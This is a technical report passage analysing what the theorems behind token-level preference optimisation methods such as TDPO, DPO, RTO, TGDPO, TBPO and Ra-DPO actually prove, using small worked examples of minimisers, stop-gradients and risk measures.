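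S₁(y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β D_π(y)

and the loss

L_TDPO1 = −E[ log σ( S₁(y_w) − S₁(y_l) ) ]

Without the D terms, this is the DPO loss. Computing the D terms requires both models' full next-token distributions at every position, but no newly generated text.

The two-token example shows the effect of the extra term. At β = 1, the one-step policy follows a with another a 98.2% of the time. The log-ratio of that second a is log(0.982/0.5) = 0.675, which is less than its advantage of 2. Adding the divergence at the prefix, 1.325, gives 2. DPO's score omits this divergence, so it would predict that aa beats ba in 66% of comparisons instead of the correct 88%.

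In TDPO1, a larger forward KL divergence along the rejected response raises the loss, but a larger divergence along the preferred response lowers it, as Zeng and colleagues note in their analysis of the gradient. The two terms therefore do not both constrain how far each token's distribution may move, although they describe the terms as constraints.

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) gives a more natural reading of the forward divergence. Suppose we use least squares to fit β times the log-ratios at a prefix, plus a free constant for that prefix, to the advantages, with tokens drawn from the reference. The best constant is β times the forward divergence. It replaces the unknown normalising term and equals it at the solution. TDPO1 uses the same quantity in a preference loss. It is part of the score rather than an extra safeguard, so strengthening or weakening it would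 change the solution.

### What TDPO1 converges to

The preference formula was derived for π₁, but training starts from a different policy. The loss measures how well that policy's scores predict the judges' choices. It does not measure expected reward or the token-level objective, so a lower loss does not by itself mean the policy has improved.

A calculation made for this report shows the difference in the first section's two-token case, where the rewards are 4 for AC, 0 for AD and 1 for both BC and BD. The calculation sets β to 1 and compares every pair of different responses equally often. A policy that starts with A only 15% of the time, and otherwise chooses as the one-step policy does, lowers the TDPO1 loss from 0.693 to 0.667, but it also lowers the expected reward from 1.50 to 1.44. The loss is linked to the improvement lemma only at its exact minimiser, so we need to know which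 policy that is.

Suppose that the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, that comparisons are unlimited and include every pair of responses the reference can produce, and that the policy can take any form. For each pair, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. The one-step policy achieves this for all pairs at once, so any other minimiser must do the same. Its scores can then differ from the rewards only by a constant c for the prompt:

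S₁(y) = r(x, y) − c

DPO's minimiser satisfies the same equation with DPO's score, so the equation alone does not identify the policy. The form of the score does. Each token contributes

β log( π(z | s) / π_ref(z | s) ) + β KL( π_ref(· | s) ‖ π(· | s) )

and this averages to zero over the reference's next tokens, whatever π is, because the second term is minus the average of the first. If the reference completes a response from the prefix s, the tokens still to come therefore add nothing to the score on average. The expected final score equals the score accumulated so far.

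By the equation above, the expected final score is also V_ref(s) − c. The score accumulated at every prefix must then be V_ref(s) − c, and one more token changes it by V_ref(s plus z) − V_ref(s), which is the advantage A_ref(s, z). Setting this equal to the token's contribution and solving for π gives

π(z | s) ∝ π_ref(z | s) exp( A_ref(s, z)/β )

This is the one-step policy, the only policy that minimises the loss. Using advantages instead of action values makes no difference, since the two differ by the same amount for every token at a given prefix.

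A martingale is a running sum whose expected next change is always zero. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to prove the corresponding result for a squared loss in which an automatic checker supplies the reward. That result also requires the reference's expected reward on each prompt, which cancels when the data are comparisons. This report extends the result to the preference loss. Only the proof averages over the reference's tokens, so the compared responses can come from any source, provided that none are missing.

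### Two targets from the same data

Given the same perfect data, DPO reaches the sequence-level optimum and TDPO1 reaches the one-step policy. Zhang shows that multiplying the one-step policy's token probabilities gives the sequence-level optimum only if the log normalising terms along a response add up to the same total for every response to the prompt. This always holds for single-token responses but usually not for longer ones.

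In the two-token example, the total is 1.325 for responses that start with a and zero for those that start with b. The one-step policy therefore underweights responses starting with a by a factor of e^1.325, or about 3.8, relative to those starting with b. It chooses each first token equally often, while the sequence-level optimum chooses a about 3.8 times as often as b.

At β = 1, the one-step policy has an expected reward of 2.96 and the sequence-level optimum 3.52, a difference of 0.56. This comparison favours the optimum because it is further from the reference, with a divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) of about 0.66 compared with about 0.30 for the one-step policy. Raising β to about 1.68 for the optimum lowers its divergence to 0.30 and its expected reward to 3.07, so the difference at equal divergence is 0.11.

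The sequence-level optimum never loses such a comparison, because no policy with the same divergence has a higher reward. Zhou and colleagues object on these grounds to steering a model by the reference's own action values, warning that it can produce both a lower reward and a large divergence. Lowering β helps the one-step policy very little here, because it starts with *a* only half the time and so cannot earn more than 3.

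### TDPO2 and the weight α

Zeng and colleagues do not stop at TDPO1. Its gradient tends to increase the forward divergence along preferred responses, and they would rather have stable training than fast training. TDPO2 changes the loss in two ways:

L_TDPO2 = −E[ log σ( u − α( β D_π(y_l) − sg[β D_π(y_w)] ) ) ]

Here u is the difference between the two responses' DPO scores. The weight α sets the strength of the divergence terms, and Zeng and colleagues use 0.5 unless they state otherwise. The stop-gradient operator, sg, keeps a number's value but makes the software treat it as a constant when computing the update. The divergence along the preferred response therefore still affects the loss for each pair, but training no longer optimises it directly.

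The two changes have separate effects. Since the stop-gradient does not alter the value of the loss at any policy, it does not alter the exact minimiser either. To find that minimiser we can ignore the operator and give each response the score

S_α(y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + αβ D_π(y)

With the same ideal data as before, these scores must again equal the rewards up to a constant. The policy that achieves this, worked out here, assigns each prefix an implied value W(s), calculated backwards from the end. A complete response has its reward as its value. For every other prefix,

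W(s) = (1 − α) M(s) + α E_ref[ W(s plus z) ]

M(s) = β log E_ref[ exp( W(s plus z)/β ) ]

where the averages run over the reference's next tokens z. M(s) is a soft maximum, which lies between the average of the next values and the largest of them and approaches the largest as β falls. The policy itself is

π_α(z | s) ∝ π_ref(z | s) exp( W(s plus z)/β )

We can check this by taking the logarithm of the policy. The log-ratio for z is (W(s plus z) − M(s))/β, and the negative of its average over the reference's tokens is the forward divergence, (M(s) − E_ref[W(s plus z)])/β. Adding β times the log-ratio to αβ times the divergence gives W(s plus z) − W(s), so the scores telescope to r(x, y) − W(x), as required. Working backwards from the last token also shows that no other policy fits, because the values of the next prefixes determine both W(s) and the probabilities.

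At α = 1, only the average remains, so W is the reference's value and the policy is TDPO1's. At α = 0, only the soft maximum remains, and the policy is DPO's sequence-level optimum. Zhang reaches the α = 0 case differently, showing that token-by-token regression recovers the sequence-level optimum if soft values replace the reference's advantages.

At intermediate weights, a prefix's value is calculated as if the continuation came partly from the reference and partly from the improved policy. In the two-token example with α = 0.5 and β = 1, the prefix a has a soft maximum of 3.325 and an average of 2, so its implied value is halfway between them, at 2.66. The prefix b has value 2. The policy therefore starts with a 66% of the time and has an expected reward of 3.27.

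### Improvement for other values of α

For α below 1, π_α can violate the per-prefix condition. This happens in the tree from Zhou and colleagues, where the right branch offers the higher reward but the reference rarely obtains it. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, π_α takes the right branch 94% of the time. Its average advantage at the prompt is −0.022, which violates the condition, yet its expected reward is 0.945, compared with 0.075 for the reference.

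A different argument, also worked out here, shows that π_α does at least as well as the reference for any α from 0 to 1. The soft maximum M(s) is the highest attainable value of the average W of the next prefix minus β times the KL divergence from the reference, and π_α attains it. W(s) is a blend of M(s) and an average that is at most M(s), so W(s) is also at most M(s). Working backwards from complete responses, it follows that the penalised objective of π_α from any prefix s is at least M(s).

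W(s) is also at least the average of the next values under the reference, so working backwards again shows that W(s) is at least V_ref(s). Together, these inequalities show that the penalised objective of π_α, and hence its expected reward, is at least the value of the reference from every prefix.

The argument fails when α exceeds 1, because W(s) then falls below the average. The policy penalises a prefix whose continuations have unequal rewards, even though it will choose the good ones. In the example with rewards 4, 0, 1 and 1, setting α to 5 and β to 1 gives A an implied value of −3.3 and B a value of 1. The exact minimiser almost always starts with B and has an expected reward of 1.04, compared with the reference's 1.50. Zeng and colleagues tried weights up to 5 in one experiment and reported that high values made the reward difficult to optimise. Their runs included the stop-gradient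 and a trained network, so this calculation may or may not explain the difficulty.

### What the stop-gradient changes

α determines the minimiser of TDPO2, but the stop-gradient removes part of the true gradient from the training updates. Training may therefore not come to rest at a policy that minimises the loss.

The logistic loss weights each update by the probability the policy assigned to the outcome that did not occur. If judges prefer response y to y′ with probability p, and the policy's scores predict p exactly, the weight is 1 − p when y wins and p when y′ wins. These outcomes occur with probabilities p and 1 − p, so each contributes p(1 − p) on average. Without the stop-gradient, their gradients point in opposite directions and cancel.

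With it, the log-ratios still cancel but the divergences do not. Only the loser's divergence has a gradient. A win for y pushes D_π(y′) down, a win for y′ pushes D_π(y) down, and nothing pushes either back up. The average gradient of the loss is

α β p(1 − p) ∇[ D_π(y) + D_π(y′) ]

A training step moves against this gradient, which reduces both divergences and moves the policy towards the reference. Over all the comparisons, this effect is zero only if the policy already equals the reference at every prefix in the data. So a policy that matches the preferences exactly is not stationary under TDPO2, unless all responses to a prompt have equal rewards or α is zero. This result is also derived here.

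The effect is easiest to see with one-token responses. Both responses in a pair then have the same single prefix, so their divergences are equal and the divergence terms add nothing to the value of the loss. Suppose two such responses are equally likely under the reference model and judges prefer the first 88% of the time. At β = 1, DPO and TDPO1 both converge to producing the first response 88% of the time, while TDPO2 with α = 0.5 converges to 84%.

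The table gives the corresponding figures for the two-token example at β = 1, all calculated for this report. Only the row with the stop-gradient depends on how often each pair of different responses occurs in the data, and it was calculated with all such pairs equally frequent.

| Method | Starts with a | Follows a with a | Expected reward | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDPO1 (α = 1) | 50% | 98.2% | 2.96 | 0.30 |
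| TDPO2, α = 0.5, with stop-gradient | 58% | 95.4% | 3.05 | 0.31 |
| TDPO2, α = 0.5, without stop-gradient | 66% | 98.2% | 3.27 | 0.45 |
| DPO (α = 0) | 79% | 98.2% | 3.52 | 0.66 |

The stop-gradient removes 0.22 of reward and about a third of the divergence. A developer who wants a model close to the reference may welcome this. The policy with the stop-gradient has slightly higher reward than TDPO1 here, at nearly the same divergence. But the pull is a regulariser that does not appear in the derivation from the objective, and its strength depends on which responses the dataset happens to compare and how evenly judges split between them.

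The problem comes from stopping only one of the two gradients. If both divergences were treated as constants, the remaining log-ratio terms would still cancel, and an exact match would remain stationary. *VIMPO* (2026), a later method that trains on rewards, also stops the gradient of its KL term, and gives the reason that the policy could otherwise lower the loss by manipulating that term without bringing its log-ratios into line with the rewards. Its loss is a squared error, so if the fit is exact for every response, every update is zero. In TDPO2, single updates never vanish, so an exact match is stationary only if wins and losses balance.

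Even with a squared loss, the gradient of the KL term is sometimes needed. Zhang drops the prompt's expected reward from one version of his loss, which leaves an error that does not vanish at the solution. He therefore keeps the gradient of the KL term so that the leftover constant does not affect the average update.

### Which variant the lemma covers

The improvement lemma applies to TDPO1's exact minimiser, because the one-step policy always meets the per-prefix condition. The guarantee depends on the ideal conditions above: Bradley–Terry judges, unlimited comparisons that cover every response, and a policy that can take any form.

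For TDPO2 with α between 0 and 1, the exact minimiser also improves on the reference under those conditions, but this does not follow from the lemma, and the updates do not converge to that minimiser. In both examples with the stop-gradient, the policy they converged to earned more reward than the reference, but neither the lemma nor the argument for general α proves that this always happens. The guarantee at the start of Zeng and colleagues' derivation therefore does not extend to TDPO2, the variant they prefer.

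## What the theorems behind other token-level methods prove

Several other token-level methods come with theorems, but few compare the trained policy with the reference. Some identify the policy that minimises a loss, and others bound how far a policy can fall short of the best one. Either kind can be used to prove improvement, but only with a further argument, which the papers do not always supply.

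### What DPO fixes at each token

DPO compares whole responses, but its exact minimiser also determines a probability for every token. The probability of token z after the prefix s is the total probability of all responses that begin with s followed by z, divided by the total probability of all responses that begin with s. A policy that gives every response the right probability therefore gives every token the right probability, at least at prefixes it can reach.

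In *From r to Q*, a follow-up to the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues work out what those token probabilities are. Let V\*(s) be the highest value of the penalised objective that any policy can reach from the prefix s. When the whole reward arrives at the end, V\* of a finished response is its reward, and for every other prefix

V\*(s) = β log E_ref[ exp( V\*(s plus z)/β ) ]

where the average runs over the reference's next tokens z. This soft Bellman equation is the previous section's formula for implied values with α = 0. A Bellman equation expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it, and this one is "soft" because it uses the soft maximum in place of the largest value. The optimal policy satisfies

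β log( π_β(z | s) / π_ref(z | s) ) = V\*(s plus z) − V\*(s)

Summed over a complete response, the right-hand side equals r(x, y) − V\*(x). Both responses in a comparison share V\*(x), so it cancels and leaves the DPO loss. The derivation requires preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model and two complete responses to the same prompt.

DPO's exact minimiser is therefore optimal from every prefix, not just from the prompt. This means it does at least as well as the reference from every prefix, although it can fail the per-prefix condition. These results don't cover a model partway through training. Rafailov and colleagues point out that DPO adjusts a reward to fit the comparisons instead of maximising a fixed one, and they don't claim that the implied values rise during training.

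### Why token rewards are not unique

Comparisons of whole responses cannot determine how much of the reward each token earned. Take any function Φ of the prefix and define new token rewards

r′(s, z) = r(s, z) + Φ(s plus z) − Φ(s)

This change is called reward shaping. Summed over a response, the Φ terms telescope to Φ of the finished response minus Φ(x). If Φ is zero for every finished response, the total reward of every response to a prompt shifts by the same amount, so the preferences and the sequence-level optimum stay the same.

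The table, calculated for this report, shows three ways of dividing the same rewards. It uses the two-token example with β = 1, in which aa has a reward of 4, ab has 0, and ba and bb each have 2.

| Division of the reward | a first | b first | a after a | b after a | Either token after b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the end | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Advantages under the reference | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
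| DPO's token rewards, β log(π_β/π_ref) | +0.457 | −0.868 | +0.675 | −3.325 | 0 |

In every row, the total for aa is 4 more than for ab and 2 more than for the responses that start with b. The rows differ at the first token because the reference does equally well after a and after b, while the optimum does better after a.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward consistent with the Bradley–Terry model has a version of the form β log(π/π_ref), so DPO loses nothing by considering only rewards of that form. They also prove that any language model is the optimal policy for some token reward, but this doesn't show that the model is better than the reference. If we score an arbitrary policy π by its own implied reward, β log(π/π_ref), its expected total is β KL(π ‖ π_ref), while the reference's is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π). Even a policy that writes gibberish therefore scores higher than the reference.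 A higher score reflects a real improvement only if the comparisons have made the implied reward match the judges' reward.

The reference's negative total also explains a commonly observed fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses during DPO. Developers often create the reference by fine-tuning a model on these responses. If the reference has learned to reproduce them, that average must fall as DPO moves the model away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues saw such a decline in their own runs. The decline alone therefore doesn't show that training has failed.

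They also checked whether a trained model's token rewards make sense. In a correct summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The DPO model's token rewards changed mostly at the altered words. This is encouraging, but it comes from a few examples, and the theorem does not ensure that token rewards learned from limited data are accurate.

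### Reinforced Token Optimization

Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), a method from Zhong and colleagues, learns a reward for each token from the comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to maximise the total reward minus the usual KL penalty.

The version with a theorem assumes that a token's reward is a weighted sum of d known features. It estimates the weights from the comparisons, lowers each token's reward in proportion to the uncertainty about it, and computes the exact optimum π̂ for the lowered rewards. With high probability,

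J(π_β) − J(π̂) ≤ 2ϱ E_β[ Σ_t u(s_t, y_t) ] − β KL(π_β ‖ π̂)

where u(s, z) measures how uncertain the data leave the reward of token z at prefix s, and ϱ is a constant. The proof has three steps. Along the best policy's responses, the lowered rewards understate the true ones by at most 2ϱ times the uncertainty. Along the responses of π̂, they do not overstate the true rewards. Finally, π̂ is the best policy for the lowered rewards, and this contributes the negative KL term.

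The theorem compares π̂ with the best policy, but we can also use it to compare π̂ with the reference. By the formula for J in the first section, the best policy beats the reference by β KL(π_ref ‖ π_β), so π̂ beats the reference whenever the bound is smaller than this amount. In the two-token example at β = 1, the amount is 0.87.

A more direct result comes from repeating the proof with the reference in place of the best policy. This step, worked out here, gives

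J(π̂) − J(π_ref) ≥ β KL(π_ref ‖ π̂) − 2ϱ E_ref[ Σ_t u(s_t, y_t) ]

If the right-hand side is positive, π̂ achieves a higher objective value than the reference, and therefore a higher expected reward. The uncertainty now matters only along the reference's responses, which a dataset is more likely to cover.

Reward shaping is a problem for both bounds. Suppose every token at every prefix has its own feature. The comparisons depend only on differences between totals, so no number of them can show whether the 4 came from the first or the second token of aa. The uncertainty about single tokens therefore never shrinks to zero, and neither does the bound. Zhong and colleagues also give a variant that measures uncertainty about the policy's average total. In this variant the shaping terms cancel except for a constant per prompt, which one could remove by measuring rewards relative to a fixed response.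 The original theorem is useful only when the features are too limited to express shaping.

The constant ϱ can also be very large. Zhong and colleagues summarise it as growing with √d, but their full expression also grows exponentially with the maximum length times the largest possible token reward. For 500 tokens and token rewards of at most 0.02, that factor is about 22,000. It arises because judges almost always choose the same response when two differ greatly in reward, so their choices give little information about the size of the difference.

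No such theorem covers the version that Zhong and colleagues train. It takes DPO's log-ratios as token rewards, adds a separately learned reward at the last token, and optimises the sum with PPO. It neither lowers uncertain rewards nor computes an exact optimum.

Spreading a fixed total reward over the tokens cannot change the optimum, so any benefit must come from easier optimisation. An ablation by Zhong and colleagues supports this. Their model did about as well as RTO on a chat benchmark when they used DPO's token rewards only for shaping, leaving each response's total equal to the ordinary learned reward. It did clearly worse when they kept RTO's total but moved all of it to the last token.

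### One choice or many

Zhong and colleagues also argue that learning takes far fewer tries with token rewards than when a whole response counts as one choice. In their setup, a learner submits responses and receives scores, where a response's score is the log-probability that a strong model assigns to it. With a vocabulary of A tokens and responses of H tokens, a learner that receives only total scores may need to try all A^H responses to find the best one. If the learner also receives each token's score, and the strong model gives the best response a probability of at least A^(−ξ), then A^(ξ+1) tries are enough, provided ξ + 1 does not exceed H.

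The learner needs fewer tries because it can discard openings. A token's probability is at most one, so the probability of a response cannot rise as it gets longer. Once an opening's probability is below A^(−ξ), no response that begins with it can be the best. With a vocabulary of two tokens, three tokens per response and ξ = 1, the learner needs four tries instead of eight.

But the learner in this argument observes token scores, which comparisons do not provide. The argument also depends on how the score is divided among tokens, because an equivalent reward that arrives entirely at the last token would give no reason to discard an opening early. Even the smaller number of tries can be impractical, since it is 2.5 billion with 50,000 tokens and ξ = 1.

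Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that generating token by token is equivalent to choosing whole responses when the chosen tokens alone determine the text, so it allows no additional policies. The two differ when new information arrives partway through, for example from a search engine. In their example, a policy that can react to a random event earns a reward of 1, while one that commits in advance earns 0.5.

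### TGDPO and the upper bound

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, use token rewards to let some tokens move further from the reference than others. They write the penalised objective as a sum over positions, J(π) = Σ_t J_t(π), where J_t is the expected reward of token t minus its part of the penalty. Their Theorem 4.1 is

max_π Σ_t J_t(π) ≤ Σ_t max_π J_t(π)

This assumes only that rewards add up over tokens. The left side uses one policy for every position, while the right side allows a different policy for each position, and that policy can also choose the earlier tokens to suit its position.

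Proving improvement requires a lower bound on the new policy's value. An upper bound on the best policy's value is not enough, because training could still make the policy worse.

In an example worked out here, the first token is a or b, and the reference chooses each half the time. Token a gives an immediate reward of 1 and nothing later. Token b gives no immediate reward, but the next token then gives a reward of 3, whatever it is. At β = 1, the sum of the separate maxima is 3.62, the best achievable J is 2.43, and the reference's J is 2.00. A policy that maximises the immediate reward minus the penalty at each prefix chooses token a 73% of the time, and its J is 1.43, which is lower than the reference's.

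The derivation in *TGDPO* leads to a policy of this kind. Zhu and colleagues replace the policy's own prefixes with those in the dataset, as Zeng and colleagues did for TDPO. Each prefix then has a separate problem, with the solution

π(z | s) = π_ref(z | s) exp( r(s, z)/β ) / Z(s)

TDPO's exponent contains the action value, which accounts for a token's later consequences. Here the exponent contains only the token's own reward, so the result depends on how the total reward is divided among the tokens. In the example, the division just described lowers the expected reward from the reference's 2 to 1.54. Moving all the reward to the last token leaves the policy unchanged, with an expected reward of 2, and using the reference's advantages as token rewards raises the expected reward to 2.76. Yet judges would make the same choices between whole responses in all three cases.

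Theorem 4.1 does not cover the replacement problem either. If all the prefixes in the data start with *a*, the separate maxima sum to only 0.62. This sum is no longer an upper bound, because 2.43 is achievable.

### How TGDPO removes the normalising term

Zhu and colleagues next multiply β by a positive weight f(s, z), which they compute from the token rewards of a DPO model trained beforehand. Solving the new formula for the reward gives

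r(s, z) = β f(s, z) [ log( π(z | s)/π_ref(z | s) ) + log Z(s) ]

The reward difference between two responses is then φ + δ, where φ contains the weighted log-ratios and δ contains the weighted normalising terms. The two responses pass through different prefixes, so the normalising terms in δ do not cancel, and computing them would require the unknown reward.

Leaving out δ changes the policy that minimises the training loss, despite the argument in Theorem 4.4 for doing so. That argument is correct for a single comparison with a fixed winner. Since δ does not depend on the policy being trained and σ is increasing, σ(φ + δ) and σ(φ) have the same maxima and the same directions of increase. But a training loss averages over many comparisons, and judges sometimes disagree. If they prefer one response with probability p, the average loss for that pair is lowest when φ + δ equals log(p/(1 − p)),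 or when φ alone equals that number if δ is left out.

Dropping δ can have a large effect. If every weight f is 1, the loss without δ is the DPO loss. In the last example, keeping δ leads to the policy that starts with b 27% of the time, while dropping it leads to the sequence-level optimum, which starts with b 88% of the time. Dropping δ happens to replace a bad policy with the best one here, but the theorem cannot explain that improvement.

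Zhu and colleagues give a token with DPO reward r̂ the weight 1 + αr̂ in a preferred response and 1 − αr̂ in a rejected one. This adds a complication when judges disagree, because the same token then has both weights, and the formula for the optimal policy gives a different answer for each. In the previous section's case of two one-token responses, DPO's exact minimiser produces the first response 88% of the time, which matches the judges' preferences. By this report's calculation, the exact minimiser for TGDPO with α = 0.5 produces it about 92% of the time.

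That policy still moves in the direction the judges prefer, but no theorem in *TGDPO* compares the trained policy with the reference. At α = 0 the method reduces to DPO and has DPO's guarantee.

### TBPO and preferences between tokens

The method in *TokenRatio*, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), aims at the one-step policy, which satisfies the per-prefix condition. A proof that training reaches this policy would therefore also prove improvement. TBPO assumes a Bradley–Terry model for the tokens at each position t:

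P(y_t preferred to y′_t) = σ( S(s_t, y_t) − S(s′_t, y′_t) )

The score S is the token's action value under the reference in the TBPO-Q variant and its advantage in the TBPO-A variant. The two tokens usually follow different prefixes, so the formula linking these preferences to the policy includes a weight for the difference between the prefixes' normalising terms.

Training compares two ratios. R_data is the odds that the rejected response's token is the better one, and R_π is the same odds as implied by the policy. The loss is the average of

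h(R_data) − h(R_π) − h′(R_π)(R_data − R_π)

where h is a strictly convex function. This is a Bregman divergence, the gap between h and its tangent line, and it is zero only when the two ratios are equal. The choice of h affects which errors count most but not which policy has zero loss. DPO's logistic loss corresponds to one such choice.

Theorem 4.3 in *TokenRatio* proves that the exact minimiser is the one-step policy if the model is sufficiently flexible and the data include every combination of prefix and token. The theorem also takes the weights and the odds between tokens as given. In practice, the method estimates the weights with a small added network or from the current policy's KL divergence. The odds are a more serious problem because the judges compared only whole responses. According to its ICML 2026 abstract, *TokenRatio* needs only these standard comparisons.

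### Whether whole responses can identify the token model

*TokenRatio* connects token-level and response-level preferences by setting the probability that one response beats another equal to the product of its tokens' probabilities of winning. When a judge must pick one of two responses, their probabilities of winning should sum to 100%, but these products can sum to less. For example, if each response has two tokens and every token comparison is even, each response wins with probability 25%, for a total of 50%. In the remaining cases each response wins one token, which is a tie that the judge cannot report.

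If we exclude the mixed outcomes, the odds multiply and the preference becomes

P(y preferred to y′) = σ( Σ_t S(s_t, y_t) − Σ_t S(s′_t, y′_t) )

For advantages and equal-length responses, this is the formula behind TDPO. The comparisons then depend only on totals, but those totals are enough to identify the one-step policy. TDPO1 recovers this policy under ideal conditions.

With action values, the formula gives different preference probabilities from those of Bradley–Terry judges. In the first section's two-token case, AC has a reward of 4 and BC a reward of 1, so Bradley–Terry judges prefer AC 95.3% of the time. The action values along the two responses add up to 6 and 2, so the formula would give 98.2%. *TokenRatio* says TBPO-Q and TBPO-A have similar test results because they estimate the same correction in different ways, but the two variants make incompatible assumptions about the same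 comparisons.

In practice, TBPO minimises a loss that treats the preferred response's token as the winner at every position, rather than fitting the totals. *TokenRatio* denies that this merely copies labels to each token, because each comparison depends on the prefixes. But the proof of Theorem 4.4, which turns the Bregman objective into a computable loss, replaces comparisons of the first t tokens with comparisons of finished responses without justifying the change.

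We can calculate the effect exactly at the first token, where both responses share a prefix. The minimiser there depends on how often responses that start with one token beat responses that start with another. In the case just mentioned, the remaining rewards are 0 for AD and 1 for BD. If all the responses come from the reference, those that start with A beat those that start with B 61% of the time. At β = 1, TBPO's exact minimiser therefore starts with A 61% of the time, compared with 73% for the one-step policy.

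The change can also go in the wrong direction. In the first section's example of a higher expected reward with a lower win rate, suppose A leads to a reward of 10 or −1 and B always leads to 0. A has the higher action value but wins only about 41% of its comparisons with B. The minimiser makes A less likely than under the reference, so the minimiser's average advantage at the prompt is negative and the per-prefix condition fails. Unlimited data would not help, because the loss fits the wrong quantity.

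The loss also stops at the end of the shorter response, so later tokens in the longer one receive no training signal from the comparison, even if errors in those tokens determined which response was preferred.

### Three kinds of theorem

These results compare different things. Theorem 4.1 of *TGDPO* fits none of the rows below because it bounds the value of the best policy but doesn't compare any other policy with it.

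| Kind of theorem | What it establishes | Where it applies | When it implies improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same optimum | The loss and the objective have the same best policy | DPO; TBPO, if comparisons between tokens were available | At the exact minimiser, because the best policy in both cases is at least as good as the reference |
| Bounded distance from the optimum | J(π_β) − J(π̂) is at most a stated error | RTO with known features and exact optimisation | When the error is smaller than β KL(π_ref ‖ π_β) |
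| Improvement over the reference | E_new[r] ≥ E_ref[r] | The lemma behind TDPO | Whenever the per-prefix condition holds, even far from the optimum |

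## Risk-sensitive objectives and their improvement claims

The theorems so far concern averages, and a model that answers well 99 times and disastrously once can still have a high average. Risk-sensitive methods give bad outcomes more weight. The one closest to the earlier proofs is risk-aware direct preference optimisation (Ra-DPO), presented at NeurIPS 2025. Zhang and colleagues repeat the derivation of TDPO with a risk measure in place of some of the averages, and their improvement lemma has the same form as the risk-neutral one. Depending on how one reads their recursion, the lemma either restates the risk-neutral one in new notation or is false, but a small change to its condition makes it true.

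### Two measures of risk

At level q, conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the worst fraction q of the rewards. If a reward is 4 or 0 with equal probability, its CVaR is 0 at 50%. At 75% the tail takes in all the zeros and half the fours, so the average is 1.33, and at 100% it is the ordinary mean of 2. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use an equivalent formula:

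CVaR_q(R) = max over η of { η − E[max(η − R, 0)]/q }

Here η is a threshold that separates the tail from the rest. At q = 75% the best threshold in the example is 4, which gives 4 − 2/0.75 = 1.33 again.

The entropic risk measure weights outcomes smoothly instead of cutting off a tail:

Ent_κ(R) = −(1/κ) log E[exp(−κR)]

It is close to the mean for small positive κ and approaches the worst possible outcome as κ grows. The table compares the measures on four simple rewards.

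| Reward | Mean | Average of the worst half | Entropic measure, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +2 or −1, equally likely | 0.50 | −1 | −0.36 |
| Always −0.2 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 4 or 0, equally likely | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |

Both measures are monotonic, meaning that they do not fall when every outcome improves. They are also translation invariant, so adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the measure, and normalised, so the measure of a guaranteed reward equals that reward. Translation invariance and normalisation cause problems for Ra-DPO.

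### Once per response or once per token

A static risk measure is applied once, to the reward of the finished response, while a nested one is applied at every token, working backwards from the end. In the first section's two-token case, the rewards are 4 for AC, 0 for AD, and 1 for both BC and BD. Under the reference policy, the static average of the worst half is 0.5. The nested version gives prefix A a value of 0, the worse of its two continuations, and prefix B a value of 1, so the prompt's value is 0, the worse of those two.

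Nesting a risk measure can quickly make it more pessimistic. Suppose that every prefix has two equally likely next tokens and that the measure averages the worst half at each step. The nested value is then the reward of the single worst response. For ten-token responses, that is one response in 1,024, whereas the static measure would average the rewards of the worst 512.

The entropic measure avoids this problem when κ is the same at every token. Its nested and static values then agree, because the exponentials average in stages just as ordinary means do. In the two-token case, both are 0.82 at κ = 1. DPO's soft value, β log E_ref[exp(V\*/β)], is already an entropic measure with κ = −1/β. The negative sign gives good outcomes more weight than bad ones.

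Zhang and colleagues choose nested risk measures because these satisfy a recursion from one state to the next, whereas the best policy for a static measure may depend on the whole history. That dependence is only a minor problem for text, because a prefix already contains the whole history.

### What the printed recursion computes

Ra-DPO defines risk-aware values by working back from the reward of the finished response. With ρ for the risk measure, the action value of a token and the value of a prefix are

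Q̃(s, z) = ρ( Ṽ(s plus z) )

Ṽ(s) = E_π[ Q̃(s, z) ]

and the risk-aware advantage is

Ã(s, z) = Q̃(s, z) − ρ( Ṽ(s) )

Lemma 3.3 is the risk-aware counterpart of the risk-neutral lemma. If the new policy's average risk-aware advantage under the old policy is at least zero at every prefix, the new policy's risk-aware value is at least as high as the old one's.

The risk measure has no effect in the first equation. A prefix and a token determine the next prefix, so Ṽ(s plus z) is a single number, and a translation-invariant, normalised measure returns a single number unchanged. So Q̃(s, z) is just Ṽ(s plus z), and the second equation takes an ordinary average of these values. Every risk-aware value is therefore an expected reward. In the two-token case, the prefix A gets the value (4 + 0)/2 = 2 whichever risk measure one chooses, because the first equation applies the measure to 4 and 0 separately,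 before the second equation averages them.

On this reading, which follows from the printed equations, Lemma 3.3 is true, but it is Zeng and colleagues' lemma and gives no guarantee about risk. Zhang and colleagues list concavity, monotonicity and translation invariance among their assumptions, but not normalisation. Dropping normalisation does not help, because the measure would then add the same constant at every token, which would only reward or penalise length.

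The problem is specific to settings like text, where each action leads to only one next state. If an action could lead to several next states, a risk measure would still have a distribution over them to evaluate after the action.

### When the measure acts on the random token

Zhang and colleagues probably intended the measure to cover the policy's random draw of the token. Their appendix expands the values with the policy's next token inside the measure, and their loss applies the measure to a token drawn from the reference. The natural definition is

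V_π(s) = ρ_{z from π}[ V_π(s plus z) ]

where the value of a finished response is its reward. This is the nested measure from the two-token case, with V(A) = 0.

Under this definition, the printed condition is too weak. In an example with one-token responses, the old policy always picks a token with reward 0, while the new policy picks tokens with rewards +2 and −1 with equal probability. The old policy's value is 0, so the advantages of the two new tokens are +2 and −1, with an average of +0.5. The condition holds, and the mean reward rises from 0 to 0.5. But the average reward over the worst half of outcomes falls from 0 to −1, and the entropic measure at κ = 1 falls from 0 to −0.36.

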